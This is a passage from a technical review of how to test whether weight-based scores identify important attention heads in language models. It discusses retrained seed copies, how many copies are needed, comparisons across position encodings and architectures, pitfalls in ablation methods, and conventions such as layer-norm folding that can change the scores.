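van der Wal and colleagues provide the most convenient set of retrained models. They also list earlier ones, including GPT-2 models that Karamcheti and colleagues trained in 2021.

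| Models | Copies | Checkpoints | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M (PolyPythias) | 10 per size | 154 per run | no larger models |
| GPT-2 small and medium (Karamcheti and colleagues) | 5 per size | 600 per run | few copies |
| Small GPT-style models (Bali and colleagues) | 50 per design and optimiser, or 5 at GPT-2 small's size | public weights for every copy | IOI ability not tested |
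| BERT-base (MultiBERTs) | 25 | 28, for 5 of the runs | BERT doesn't generate text from left to right |

The retrained GPT-2 small models are the natural first choice because they have the same architecture as the model on which the score was developed. Pythia encodes position differently, so if the score fails there, the cause could be the architecture instead of the seed. The original 70M Pythia model couldn't do the IOI task, so the best Pythia candidates for IOI are the 160M and 410M models, which make up 20 of the 50 PolyPythias runs.

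Two of those 20, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy. Before computing any scores, researchers should decide whether to include them. They have to include both if their claim covers everything the recipe produces, but can leave them out if it covers only runs that trained normally. Reporting results with and without them takes little extra work.

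The 160M set also includes three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. These runs can help explain a large difference between copies, but three of each are too few to measure how much data order and starting weights each contribute.

### How many copies it takes

Each copy gives one rank correlation $r$ between score and importance. Correlations can't exceed 1, which squeezes high values together, so it is better to average them after Fisher's transformation, as van der Wal and colleagues do with their own correlations:

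$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the $z$ values are roughly normal and have standard deviation $s$, the 95% intervals are as follows.

| Copies | Average $z$ | True standard deviation of $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 $s$ | 0.5 $s$ to 6.3 $s$ |
| 5 | ± 1.2 $s$ | 0.6 $s$ to 2.9 $s$ |
| 10 | ± 0.7 $s$ | 0.7 $s$ to 1.8 $s$ |
| 25 | ± 0.4 $s$ | 0.8 $s$ to 1.4 $s$ |
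| 50 | ± 0.3 $s$ | 0.8 $s$ to 1.2 $s$ |

Suppose five copies give correlations of 0.35, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.60. The average after transforming back is 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.59, so the score works on average. But the 95% interval for the correlation in a sixth copy is wider, from 0.13 to 0.72. Anyone using the score on a new model needs this wider interval, because it includes the variation between copies as well as the uncertainty in the average.

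Some of that variation would occur even if the score worked equally well in every copy, because each correlation comes from a limited number of heads. With 144 independent heads, chance alone gives $z$ a standard deviation of about 0.09. With 40 effective heads, one of the figures used earlier to allow for clustering within layers, the standard deviation is about 0.17. The example's standard deviation of 0.13 falls between these values, so the score might work equally well in all five copies.

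Five copies are therefore enough for a first estimate of the average, but ten are a better minimum for estimating the spread. Ten would also support a stronger claim about how often the score works. If the score passed a preset threshold in all ten copies, the lower bound on the share of copies in which it passes would be 74%, compared with 55% for five out of five.

Testing whether a score gets worse in larger models requires several copies of each size, because with only one of each we couldn't tell an effect of size from ordinary variation between runs. With ten copies each of Pythia-160M and 410M, and the same spread as in the example, the average $z$ values would have to differ by about 0.12 to be significant at the 5% level.

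## Repeating the test on other architectures

Retrained copies of GPT-2 small all share its design, so even if the predictor works on ten of them, it may still fail on a model with a different design. Newer language models differ from GPT-2 in how they encode token order, whether attention heads share some weight matrices, and whether each token passes through one MLP or a selection from many. Any of these differences can change what an important head's weights look like.

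### Position encodings and two measures of asymmetry

Without information about position, a head would give two tokens the same attention score wherever they stood in the text. Designers supply the information in three main ways:

- **Learned absolute positions**, as in GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream before the first layer.
- **ALiBi** subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with the distance between the tokens. The query and key matrices need no positional information.
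- **Rotary position embeddings (RoPE)** rotate pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by angles proportional to position, so the score depends on the distance between tokens.

In a rotary model the attention score is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R(i-j)\, W_K\, x_j$$

where $R(i-j)$ is the rotation for that distance. At distance zero it does nothing, so the QK matrix on its own describes only how a token would attend to itself.

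Li compared QK matrices across these designs with two measures. Any square matrix $W$ is the sum of a symmetric part, $(W + W^{\top})/2$, and an antisymmetric part, $(W - W^{\top})/2$. A symmetric QK matrix gives the same score when the two tokens trade places. The measures are

$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{\lVert (W - W^{\top})/2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}, \qquad \text{rotation} = \frac{\sum_r \lvert \operatorname{Im} \lambda_r \rvert}{\sum_r \lvert \lambda_r \rvert}$$

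where the $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $W$. A real eigenvalue stretches or flips vectors along one direction, while a pair of complex eigenvalues rotates them within a plane. Both measures are 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one, but they can disagree in between. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) has an asymmetry of 0.58 and no rotation at all. Random matrices score about 0.71 for asymmetry and 0.61 for rotation.

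### A signature that reverses between models

In each of seven models, Li found the five heads that attend most strongly to the previous token and ranked them by rotation among all the model's heads. The table gives their median percentile and the rank correlation between rotation and previous-token attention across all heads.

| Model | Position encoding | Percentile of the strongest five | Correlation over all heads |
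|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned absolute | 21 | 0.29 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 14 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | 89 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | 85 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, on all dimensions | 79 | 0.38 |

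A rule learned from the strongest heads in GPT-2 small therefore selects heads from the wrong end of the ranking in Pythia and Llama. The last column does not show this, because the correlation is positive in every model and higher in GPT-Neo than in Llama. Most heads barely attend to the previous token, and a correlation over all heads mainly reflects them. A replication across architectures should therefore report where the strongest heads fall in the ranking as well as the overall correlation.

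Li's explanation is that a model with learned positions can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions. This matching is roughly symmetric, but the model can't attend to later tokens, so only the earlier neighbour is available. A rotary model has to build the same behaviour from rotations. BLOOM fits this account, since with ALiBi its QK matrices don't have to handle position, but it is the only ALiBi model in the set. Head size isn't the cause, because GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410m all have 64-dimensional heads.

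In Pythia, the rotation of previous-token heads stays close to the random value of 0.61, while that of the median head falls to between 0.40 and 0.45. The high percentiles of previous-token heads in rotary models therefore don't mean that these heads acquire unusual amounts of rotation.

### Why the count is of models

Li calculated the p-value of 1/35, or 0.029, using each model as one observation, because either all the heads in a model use rotary encoding or none do. This is the smallest p-value possible with three rotary models and four others.

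This p-value is one-sided and covers only separations in the observed direction. If low percentiles in all the rotary models would have been equally interesting, it doubles to 2/35, or 0.057. If the two Pythia models are treated as one family, the comparison is between two rotary families and four other models, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value rises to 1/15.

| Models in each group | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest p, one direction | Smallest p, either direction |
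|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

With nine models split four to five, the one-sided p-value could thus be as low as 1/126. A small exception would also matter less. If the lowest rotary model fell just below the highest of the others, the p-value would double, to 0.057 with seven models but only 0.016 with nine.

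Within the sample, the separation stays perfect when Li uses the strongest one, three or ten heads instead of five, and when any one model is left out. Testing another model family with full rotary encoding and another with ALiBi would strengthen the result most.

### Head type and importance in the same models

Li also measured importance in GPT-2 small by removing either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of one head's QK matrix at a time. Summed over all heads, the increase in prediction error on ordinary text was 6.7 times as large from removing the symmetric part as from removing the antisymmetric part.

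A few heads did need the antisymmetric part to continue repeated random sequences. Removing it from induction head 5.1 raised the error from 0.21 to 1.77, and removing it from previous-token head 4.11 raised the error by about half. No spectral measure predicted which heads these would be. All the correlations were about 0.1 or less in size, and with 144 heads the standard error from chance alone is 0.08. Correlation is a weak test here because nearly all the effects are close to zero, so their ranking is mostly noise. But head 4.11, which had the second-largest effect, is only at the 22nd percentile for rotation.

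In the rotary models, Li removed the part of the attention score that distinguishes a token one place back from a token one place ahead. The removal that did the most damage on repeated sequences was always in one of the two heads that attend most to the previous token.

| Model | Head | Rank for previous-token attention | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
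| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

This is good evidence that the rotary part of those heads matters, but weaker evidence for a weight-based predictor, because the ranks come from running the models. Rotation alone would have narrowed Llama's previous-token heads to roughly the top fifth of the ranking, or about 200 heads. Most other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect when Li altered them, so even a perfect detector of previous-token heads would have found mostly unimportant ones.

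### The signature forms with the behaviour

Li also followed Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m through 22 training checkpoints each. At step 0 every head looked like a random matrix. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the head that became the main previous-token head increased its previous-token attention from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Over the same steps, its rank on a rotary version of the asymmetry measure rose from the bottom 4% of its model to the top 10%. The weights therefore didn't reveal in advance which head would take the role. The other heads lost their rotation later, over roughly the next hundredfold increase in training data.

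If a score validated on finished models depends on that slow later change, it could fail on early checkpoints, even after the behaviour has formed.

Li tested whether a model needs the signature by training two-layer models without MLPs on a task that requires induction, while penalising particular features of their QK matrices. The penalised models all still learned the task, but more slowly. Models with learned positions took 600 steps normally and 1,740 when the penalty forced their QK matrices to be symmetric. Rotary models took 940 steps normally and about 1.7 times as long under the same penalty.

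The penalised rotary models are a counterexample to reading importance from asymmetry. Their previous-token heads had an asymmetry below 0.01 but still attended to the previous token as before, because the direction came from the rotation that RoPE applies between queries and keys. The models are tiny, so this shows that such a solution is possible, but not whether large models ever learn it.

### One score for rotary models and one that crosses designs

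A researcher can respond to this problem by limiting a score to one design. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much RoPE can change a head's attention scores:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top} [R(\Delta) - I]\, W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's maximum text length. A head with a low $\rho$ attends by content, regardless of distance. Across four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and a measure of induction behaviour ranged from −0.55 to −0.74.

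Four successes in four models put the lower bound on the success rate among similar models at 47%, but this assumes the models are independent, and two of them belong to the SmolLM2 family. The score works better as a filter than for identifying induction heads. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads are in the lowest 30% of the ranking, along with about 300 other heads. Bento didn't ablate any heads, so the result concerns only head type. It also can't extend to GPT-2, which has no rotation, so every head would score zero.

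Wang's result held across position encodings. Wang used the composition scores of all the heads in a model to compute the two directions in the residual stream most involved in links between heads. Deleting those two directions removed 82–96% of the ability to copy repeated sequences in six models, including some with learned position encodings and some with rotary ones. Wang recomputed the directions for each model, which is the right way to test a formula. The result concerns a part of the residual stream that many heads share, so it doesn't rank the heads. Still, Wang ran a causal test in every model, and the result suggests that links between components may be a safer basis for a general score than the form of one head's QK matrix.

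### When heads share keys and values

Many newer models, unlike GPT-2, save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares three Pythia models without it to three Qwen2.5 models with it. The paper counts how many heads must be removed, starting with those whose removal does the most damage, for a model to lose 80% of its performance on a task.

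| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Facts that the model knows | Facts that the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The paper summarises this as grouped-query attention concentrating circuits in one or two heads, although two of the Qwen models needed six removals on repeated sequences. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its text gives eight removals but its table gives one. The general contrast is large enough to hold despite these discrepancies on two of the tasks, but on IOI the difference is only one head versus two to five.

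Part of the contrast may come from what counts as a head. Removing a shared value matrix disrupts all the query heads that use it (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models), so one removal there isn't equivalent to one in Pythia. The entry for Pythia-160M on repeated sequences is also doubtful. The model couldn't do the task in this comparison, yet Li and Wang both found that it copies repeated sequences. The paper acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so it can't attribute the result to grouped-query attention alone.

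If the concentration is real, it makes a predictor harder to test. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 query heads. If only one of them mattered for a task, the result would depend entirely on whether the score placed that head in the top 16, as required to pass at the 5% level. It would be better to score and ablate each group of heads that shares a value matrix, and to combine evidence from several tasks.

The ablation code also needs checking whenever the architecture changes. In GPT-2, the output matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. Zeroing a head's output before that step removes the head, but zeroing the same positions afterwards removes a little of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.057 between the effects of the two methods across GPT-2's 144 heads. Repeating the correct procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller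 relative of GPT-2, again identified heads that mattered more than matched controls. The paper presents this as a replication of the procedure, since nothing shows that the heads have the same role in both models.

### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Models can also solve the same task with differently organised circuits. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six were at least 98% accurate. The researchers then swapped the two numbers and patched in the original output of one head at a time to see how much of the original answer each head restored.

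In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in the middle or later layers wrote a signal that separated "yes" from "no" prompts. Before those heads, the two kinds of prompt overlapped in a plot of the residual stream's two main directions of variation. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the separation was already visible before the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen circuit doesn't generalise to the other families.

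| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The share of the answer that each head restored supports this conclusion for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. For Llama, the conclusion therefore depends on when the signal appears. A plot of two directions can miss a signal along a third, so a trained classifier would better test whether the Qwen models really lack the signal earlier.

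Llama-3 and Gemma-2 both use grouped-query attention. If Gemma's circuit is as spread out as it looks, sharing keys and values isn't enough to concentrate a circuit, and something else about the Qwen models must contribute.

### The same four tasks at one billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, meaning every token passes through the same MLPs. In OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has 64 smaller MLPs, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The tasks were IOI, comparing years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

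For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers. On IOI, a different selection mattered most in each model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
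| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Five heads that attend like name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that attend like S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A score that had learned to recognise name movers in GPT-2 small would do well in OLMoE. In Pythia, it would select heads whose removal slightly improves the answers. In OLMo, the result would be unclear, because removing five random heads from the same layers lowered performance by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.

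Removing the S-inhibition-like heads left OLMoE's accuracy unchanged but cut its average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A test based on accuracy alone would have classed those heads as unimportant.

Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads at the same effect size. This claim is weak because two effects will almost never be exactly equal. Previous-token heads were the main group in five of the 12. On the city task, removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE, which looks more like agreement than disagreement. The IOI results are stronger evidence that the type of important head can change.

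On Xu's IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, whereas "Interpretability in the Wild", which mapped the circuit, reported 99.3% on very similar sentences. This gap is unexplained. Anyone reusing the prompts should first find its cause, because a test that can't reproduce the best-known result may have a fault that would also affect results on new models.

On the sequence task in OLMo, all five selected heads were in layer 0, and removing them lowered performance by 81 points. Removing five other heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average, so most of the drop had little to do with which heads Xu chose. The same may be true of the Qwen2.5 results, where the most important head for IOI in the two larger models is in layer 0 but the control for that test came from a middle layer.

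### A grouping method that failed with expert routing

A statistic that identifies important heads in dense models may not do so in OLMoE, where each task depends on different combinations of experts. Xu (2026) tested this in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* with a statistic computed from activity, not from weights. The method groups heads that focus their attention on the same examples. The closure test then sets one group's outputs to zero and checks whether this does more damage than removing random heads.

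| Model and text | Heads in the group | Rise in error, group removed | Rise in error, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | 2.69 | 1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | 1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, ordinary text like that used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
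| OLMoE, other ordinary text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

Xu counts all four tests in dense models as passes, one of them weak. In Pythia on ordinary text, removing the group barely changed prediction error, but it lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 and accuracy from 28% to 21%. The OLMoE result shows that a pattern can be real without identifying heads that the model needs. Removing the group improved predictions, but the group wasn't a statistical accident, because it matched known head types more closely than groups found in ten random divisions of the same text.

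The four passes on dense models are not equally convincing, and the tests on ordinary text are stronger evidence than those on repeated sequences. OLMo was right on only 1% of the repeated sequences before Xu removed anything, and both models' errors on them were close to what uniform guessing would give. Each test also used only five random sets, too few to support the very large standard scores the paper reports.

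Expert models can have important groups of heads, despite the failure in OLMoE. On IOI, removing OLMoE's name-mover-like heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with less than one point for random heads. The failure was of one method for finding such groups, in one expert model and on one kind of text. Xu also notes that zero ablation could be especially disruptive in expert models, so the test is worth repeating with mean ablation. A weight-based score that has passed only in dense models needs the same kind of test in expert models before anyone relies on it there.

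### Eleven models described, four ablated

Computing a score for another model takes little work, but measuring importance in it requires new ablations. Published studies therefore often describe many more models than they test. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition to split attention matrices into components and flagged those stronger than a random matrix should contain. They describe these outliers in 11 models, though for one they could examine only the output matrices.

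The causal evidence is much narrower. Ablations of components or individual weights covered four models, but only Mistral-7B had all its outliers removed. Its accuracy on three benchmarks then fell nearly to chance. The comparison, which removed similar numbers of weaker components, used LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2. No model received both treatments across all its attention matrices, so differences between the models could explain part of the contrast.

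| What Dewage and colleagues did | Models |
|---|---|
| Counted outliers in attention matrices | 11 |
| Ablated anything | 4 |
| Removed weaker components from all types of attention matrix | 2 |
| Removed all outliers | 1 |

The extra tests matter because a rule that strong components are the important ones can miss weak components that performance depends on. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing about 7,000 weak components from the value matrices lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 66% to 25%, which is chance level.

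Dewage and colleagues found 219 outliers per layer in the value matrices of LLaMA-3, which uses grouped-query attention, and 1,392 in those of LLaMA-2. Much of the difference comes from matrix size, since LLaMA-3's value matrix has at most 1,024 components per layer and LLaMA-2's has 4,096. As a share of components, the outliers make up 21% in LLaMA-3 and 34% in LLaMA-2. Any score that counts or sums components needs to be adjusted for matrix size before researchers use it to compare models with different designs.

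For a claim about importance, the number of models in the earlier lower-bound formula should include only those with ablation results. If eleven models have been described but only one has been fully ablated, that number is one.

### Choosing models so that the causes can be separated

Testing the predictor on pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect would be more informative than adding whichever models are popular, because it would help show which design feature matters. Llama-3, for example, differs from GPT-2 in position encoding, key sharing, size and training data, so if the predictor fails on Llama-3, there are at least four possible causes.

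| Feature that varies | Pair of existing models | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, both trained on the Pile dataset | GPT-Neo limits some layers to nearby tokens |
| Key and value sharing | LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with the same width and number of layers | developer and training data |
| Expert routing | OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, with similar designs and data | total size and length of training |
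| Training data | Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, both dense | tokenizer and several design details |

None of these pairs is perfectly matched. If a score works in both members of a pair, the feature probably isn't decisive for it. If it works in only one, the other explanations in the last column still need to be ruled out.

Training small models for the purpose gives a cleaner answer. With two options for each of the four features there are 16 combinations, but eight are enough to estimate the average effect of each feature:

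| Model | Position encoding | Keys and values | MLPs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absolute | separate | dense | A |
| 2 | rotary | separate | dense | B |
| 3 | absolute | shared | dense | B |
| 4 | rotary | shared | dense | A |
| 5 | absolute | separate | experts | B |
| 6 | rotary | separate | experts | A |
| 7 | absolute | shared | experts | A |
| 8 | rotary | shared | experts | B |

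Each option appears in four models, and each pair of options from different features appears together in two. Comparing the four rotary models with the four absolute ones therefore balances the other three features. The design can't distinguish every interaction from the others. For example, if rotary encoding helped the score only when heads share keys, the result would look the same as a particular interaction between expert routing and training data. Running all 16 combinations would remove this ambiguity.

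The models should be large enough to do at least two of the test tasks, and the researcher must confirm that each one can before counting its score. Training each of the eight designs with three seeds would take 24 runs and show whether the differences between designs are larger than those between seeds of the same design. The researcher should compute the score with one fixed formula and ablate heads in all 24 models.

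## Independent implementations and predictions made in advance

A team that tests its score on 24 models with one script repeats any mistake in that script 24 times. Catching the mistake requires different code, preferably written by different people. Knowing which result to expect can still influence them, so it also helps to record a prediction before the experiment.

### Three grades of checking

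Researchers use the word "replication" for several kinds of work, which catch different errors.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the authors' code | missing files, undocumented settings, numbers copied wrongly into the paper | bugs, which produce the same wrong number again |
| Rewriting the method from its description, with the same model and labels | bugs, steps the description leaves out, ambiguous formulas | wrong labels, results peculiar to that model |
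| A new team testing new models with its own labels | wrong labels, results peculiar to one model | mistakes in any code or data the two teams share |

An independent implementation of a weight-based score is easy to check because computing the score usually involves no random sampling. Two correct implementations should give every pair of heads the same score, apart from rounding. Comparing the scores of all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small is a much stricter check than comparing one AUROC, which could match even if many of the scores differ.

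It makes sense for a new team to check that its code reproduces the published scores for GPT-2 small before testing new models. A poor result on a new model with new labels could come from the code, the model or the labels, and the code is a less likely cause if it has already passed this check.

### Code conventions that change the score

The convention with the best-documented effect concerns layer normalisation. Before each attention layer, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. Researchers often simplify the model by folding the scales into the next weight matrices and centring the weights, which removes anything that the mean subtraction would delete anyway:

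$$W_Q' = W_Q D_\gamma C, \qquad W_O' = C\, W_O, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here $D_\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the learned scales, and the key and value matrices change in the same way as $W_Q$. With a matching change to the biases, the model's predictions stay the same.

Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 strongest links on each route in GPT-2 small before and after this change, and counted the links that appeared in both lists.

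| Route | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Keys | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Values | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Two teams could therefore apply the composition score correctly to the same model and publish almost completely different lists of its strongest query links.

For composition scores, folding is probably better because the learned scale acts between the two heads. If the scale is close to zero in some dimension, a later head can barely read what earlier heads write there, and only the folded weights reflect this. Li folds the scales in, but Yamagiwa and colleagues used the original weights for their main comparison, so their near-chance result for the composition score may not hold for folded weights.

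Software can also make this choice without the researcher noticing. TransformerLens, which many interpretability researchers use to load models, folded and centred weights by default in the past. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader that leaves the published weights unchanged, and version 4.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. The migration guide explains how to restore the old processing with one extra command. Someone who moves an old script to the new loader and omits that command could get different composition scores without any error message.

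Several other conventions need checking:

- **Centring.** This is safe only if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean. Llama's doesn't, so centring the weights that write to its residual stream would change its predictions.
- **Matrix order.** A misplaced transpose can turn a query link into a key link. Suppose a later head's queries read only the first of two dimensions and its keys only the second, and an earlier head writes only to the first. The query score should be 1 and the key score 0, but transposing the QK matrix by mistake swaps them.
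- **Shared keys and values.** In models with grouped-query attention, code often copies each shared matrix once per query head. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct this produced so many ties that Yamagiwa and colleagues left the model out of their search for hubs. The order in which software lists tied heads could then decide which ones reach the top ten.
- **Numerical precision.** Li did the spectral calculations in 64-bit arithmetic, although Llama's weights were stored with only 16 bits. The extra precision prevents further rounding errors but can't recover digits the stored weights never had.

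Precision also affects the ablations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to another expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that at half precision, the logits of Mixtral, one such model, have errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests skipping the weight processing to reduce them. A researcher who wants folded weights for the score can compute the score on a folded copy of the model and run the ablations on the original.

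You can catch many of these mistakes by calculating attention scores from the extracted QK matrix and comparing them with the model's own. Li did this and matched the model's scores to within 0.0001 in models with learned positions. In rotary models, the QK matrix alone can reproduce only the score a token gives itself. This check doesn't cover the OV matrix, so it can't validate a link score on its own.

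### The invariance test

A head's query and key matrices can change without affecting its attention, as long as the changes cancel. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $G$,

$$(G W_Q)^{\top} (G^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^{\top} G^{\top} G^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The two versions are the same head written in different numbers, so a score that is supposed to describe the head must be the same for both. Consider a head with only two dimensions:

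$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $G$ gives

$$G W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 20 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^{-\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both versions have the same QK matrix:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

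A score based on the size of the query matrix rises from 2.4 to 22.4, although the head behaves exactly the same. If another head had a query norm of 5, the two heads would swap places in the ranking. The norm of the QK matrix is 3.3 in both versions.

Link scores can fail in the same way. Suppose an earlier head writes only in the direction (−2, 1). The simplified composition score, which multiplies only the later head's query matrix and the earlier head's output matrix, falls from 0.18 to 0.02. The full composition score stays at 0.19 because it uses the whole QK matrix. The projection kernel also stays the same, because $G$ doesn't change which directions the queries can read. In the comparison by Yamagiwa and colleagues, the simplified score had a better average than the full one in all three models. The simplified score may therefore contain useful information about trained weights,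 but its value depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

To run the test, a researcher applies a random $G$ to each head, confirms that the logits haven't changed, and recomputes the score. Li found that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix stayed the same to about 14 decimal places. In GPT-2, the query and key biases must change along with the matrices. In a rotary model, most choices of $G$ alter the attention because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices, but multiplying one matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it always leaves the attention unchanged. To test the value and output matrices, the researcher replaces $W_V$ with $H W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O H^{-1}$.

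Folding doesn't change the model's behaviour either, so a composition score computed on whatever weights the software supplies fails a broader version of this test. Always folding first solves the problem. But passing the test only shows that a score is well defined. Li's measures pass it but give almost no information about which heads matter in GPT-2 small.

### Shared code and shared labels

Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they depend on the same software. Li and Yamagiwa et al. both used TransformerLens. Its older versions rebuilt every supported model inside the library, and Larson calls any difference from the original model "a latent source of bugs". If such a bug had a 5% chance of affecting a score, two studies using the library would have a 5% chance of both being wrong. If they used separate code with independent bugs, each with a 5% chance of affecting the score,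 that chance would be 0.25%. Newer versions reduce this risk by running the original implementation, but studies that use them still share the code that reads out the weights.

Most tests in GPT-2 small also share their labels, which come from the IOI list in "Interpretability in the Wild", so an error in that list affects all of them. When Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed how strongly each head attends to repeated tokens, they replaced head 0.10 with 0.5 as a duplicate-token head. This shows that the label depends on the method, though 0.10 may still belong to the circuit, since the original researchers found it by patching.

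The tests on BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct were somewhat more independent. Another group's IOI analysis supplied 30 of the 44 labelled heads in BLOOM and 26 of the 41 in Qwen, and Yamagiwa and colleagues added the rest from attention patterns. But the team that proposed applying the projection kernel to attention heads also wrote the code and ran the comparison.

As of early December 2026, no team appears to have published a test of another team's weight-based head score in which it reimplemented the score from its description and compared it with the effects of ablation. The composition score comes closest, because several teams have computed it. Merullo and colleagues and Yamagiwa and colleagues both found it weak in GPT-2 small, but they tested it on the same circuit. Other studies use the score without testing whether it predicts importance. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise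 Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks key-composition scores between the heads of a two-layer model during training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) defines the score in almost the same words, so the two probably don't count as separate implementations.

Tigges and colleagues reused a different test, which checks whether a name mover's OV matrix copies names, on Pythia models throughout training. That supports using the test to identify a type of head in new models, but not to predict importance.

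### A replication that went beyond the headline result

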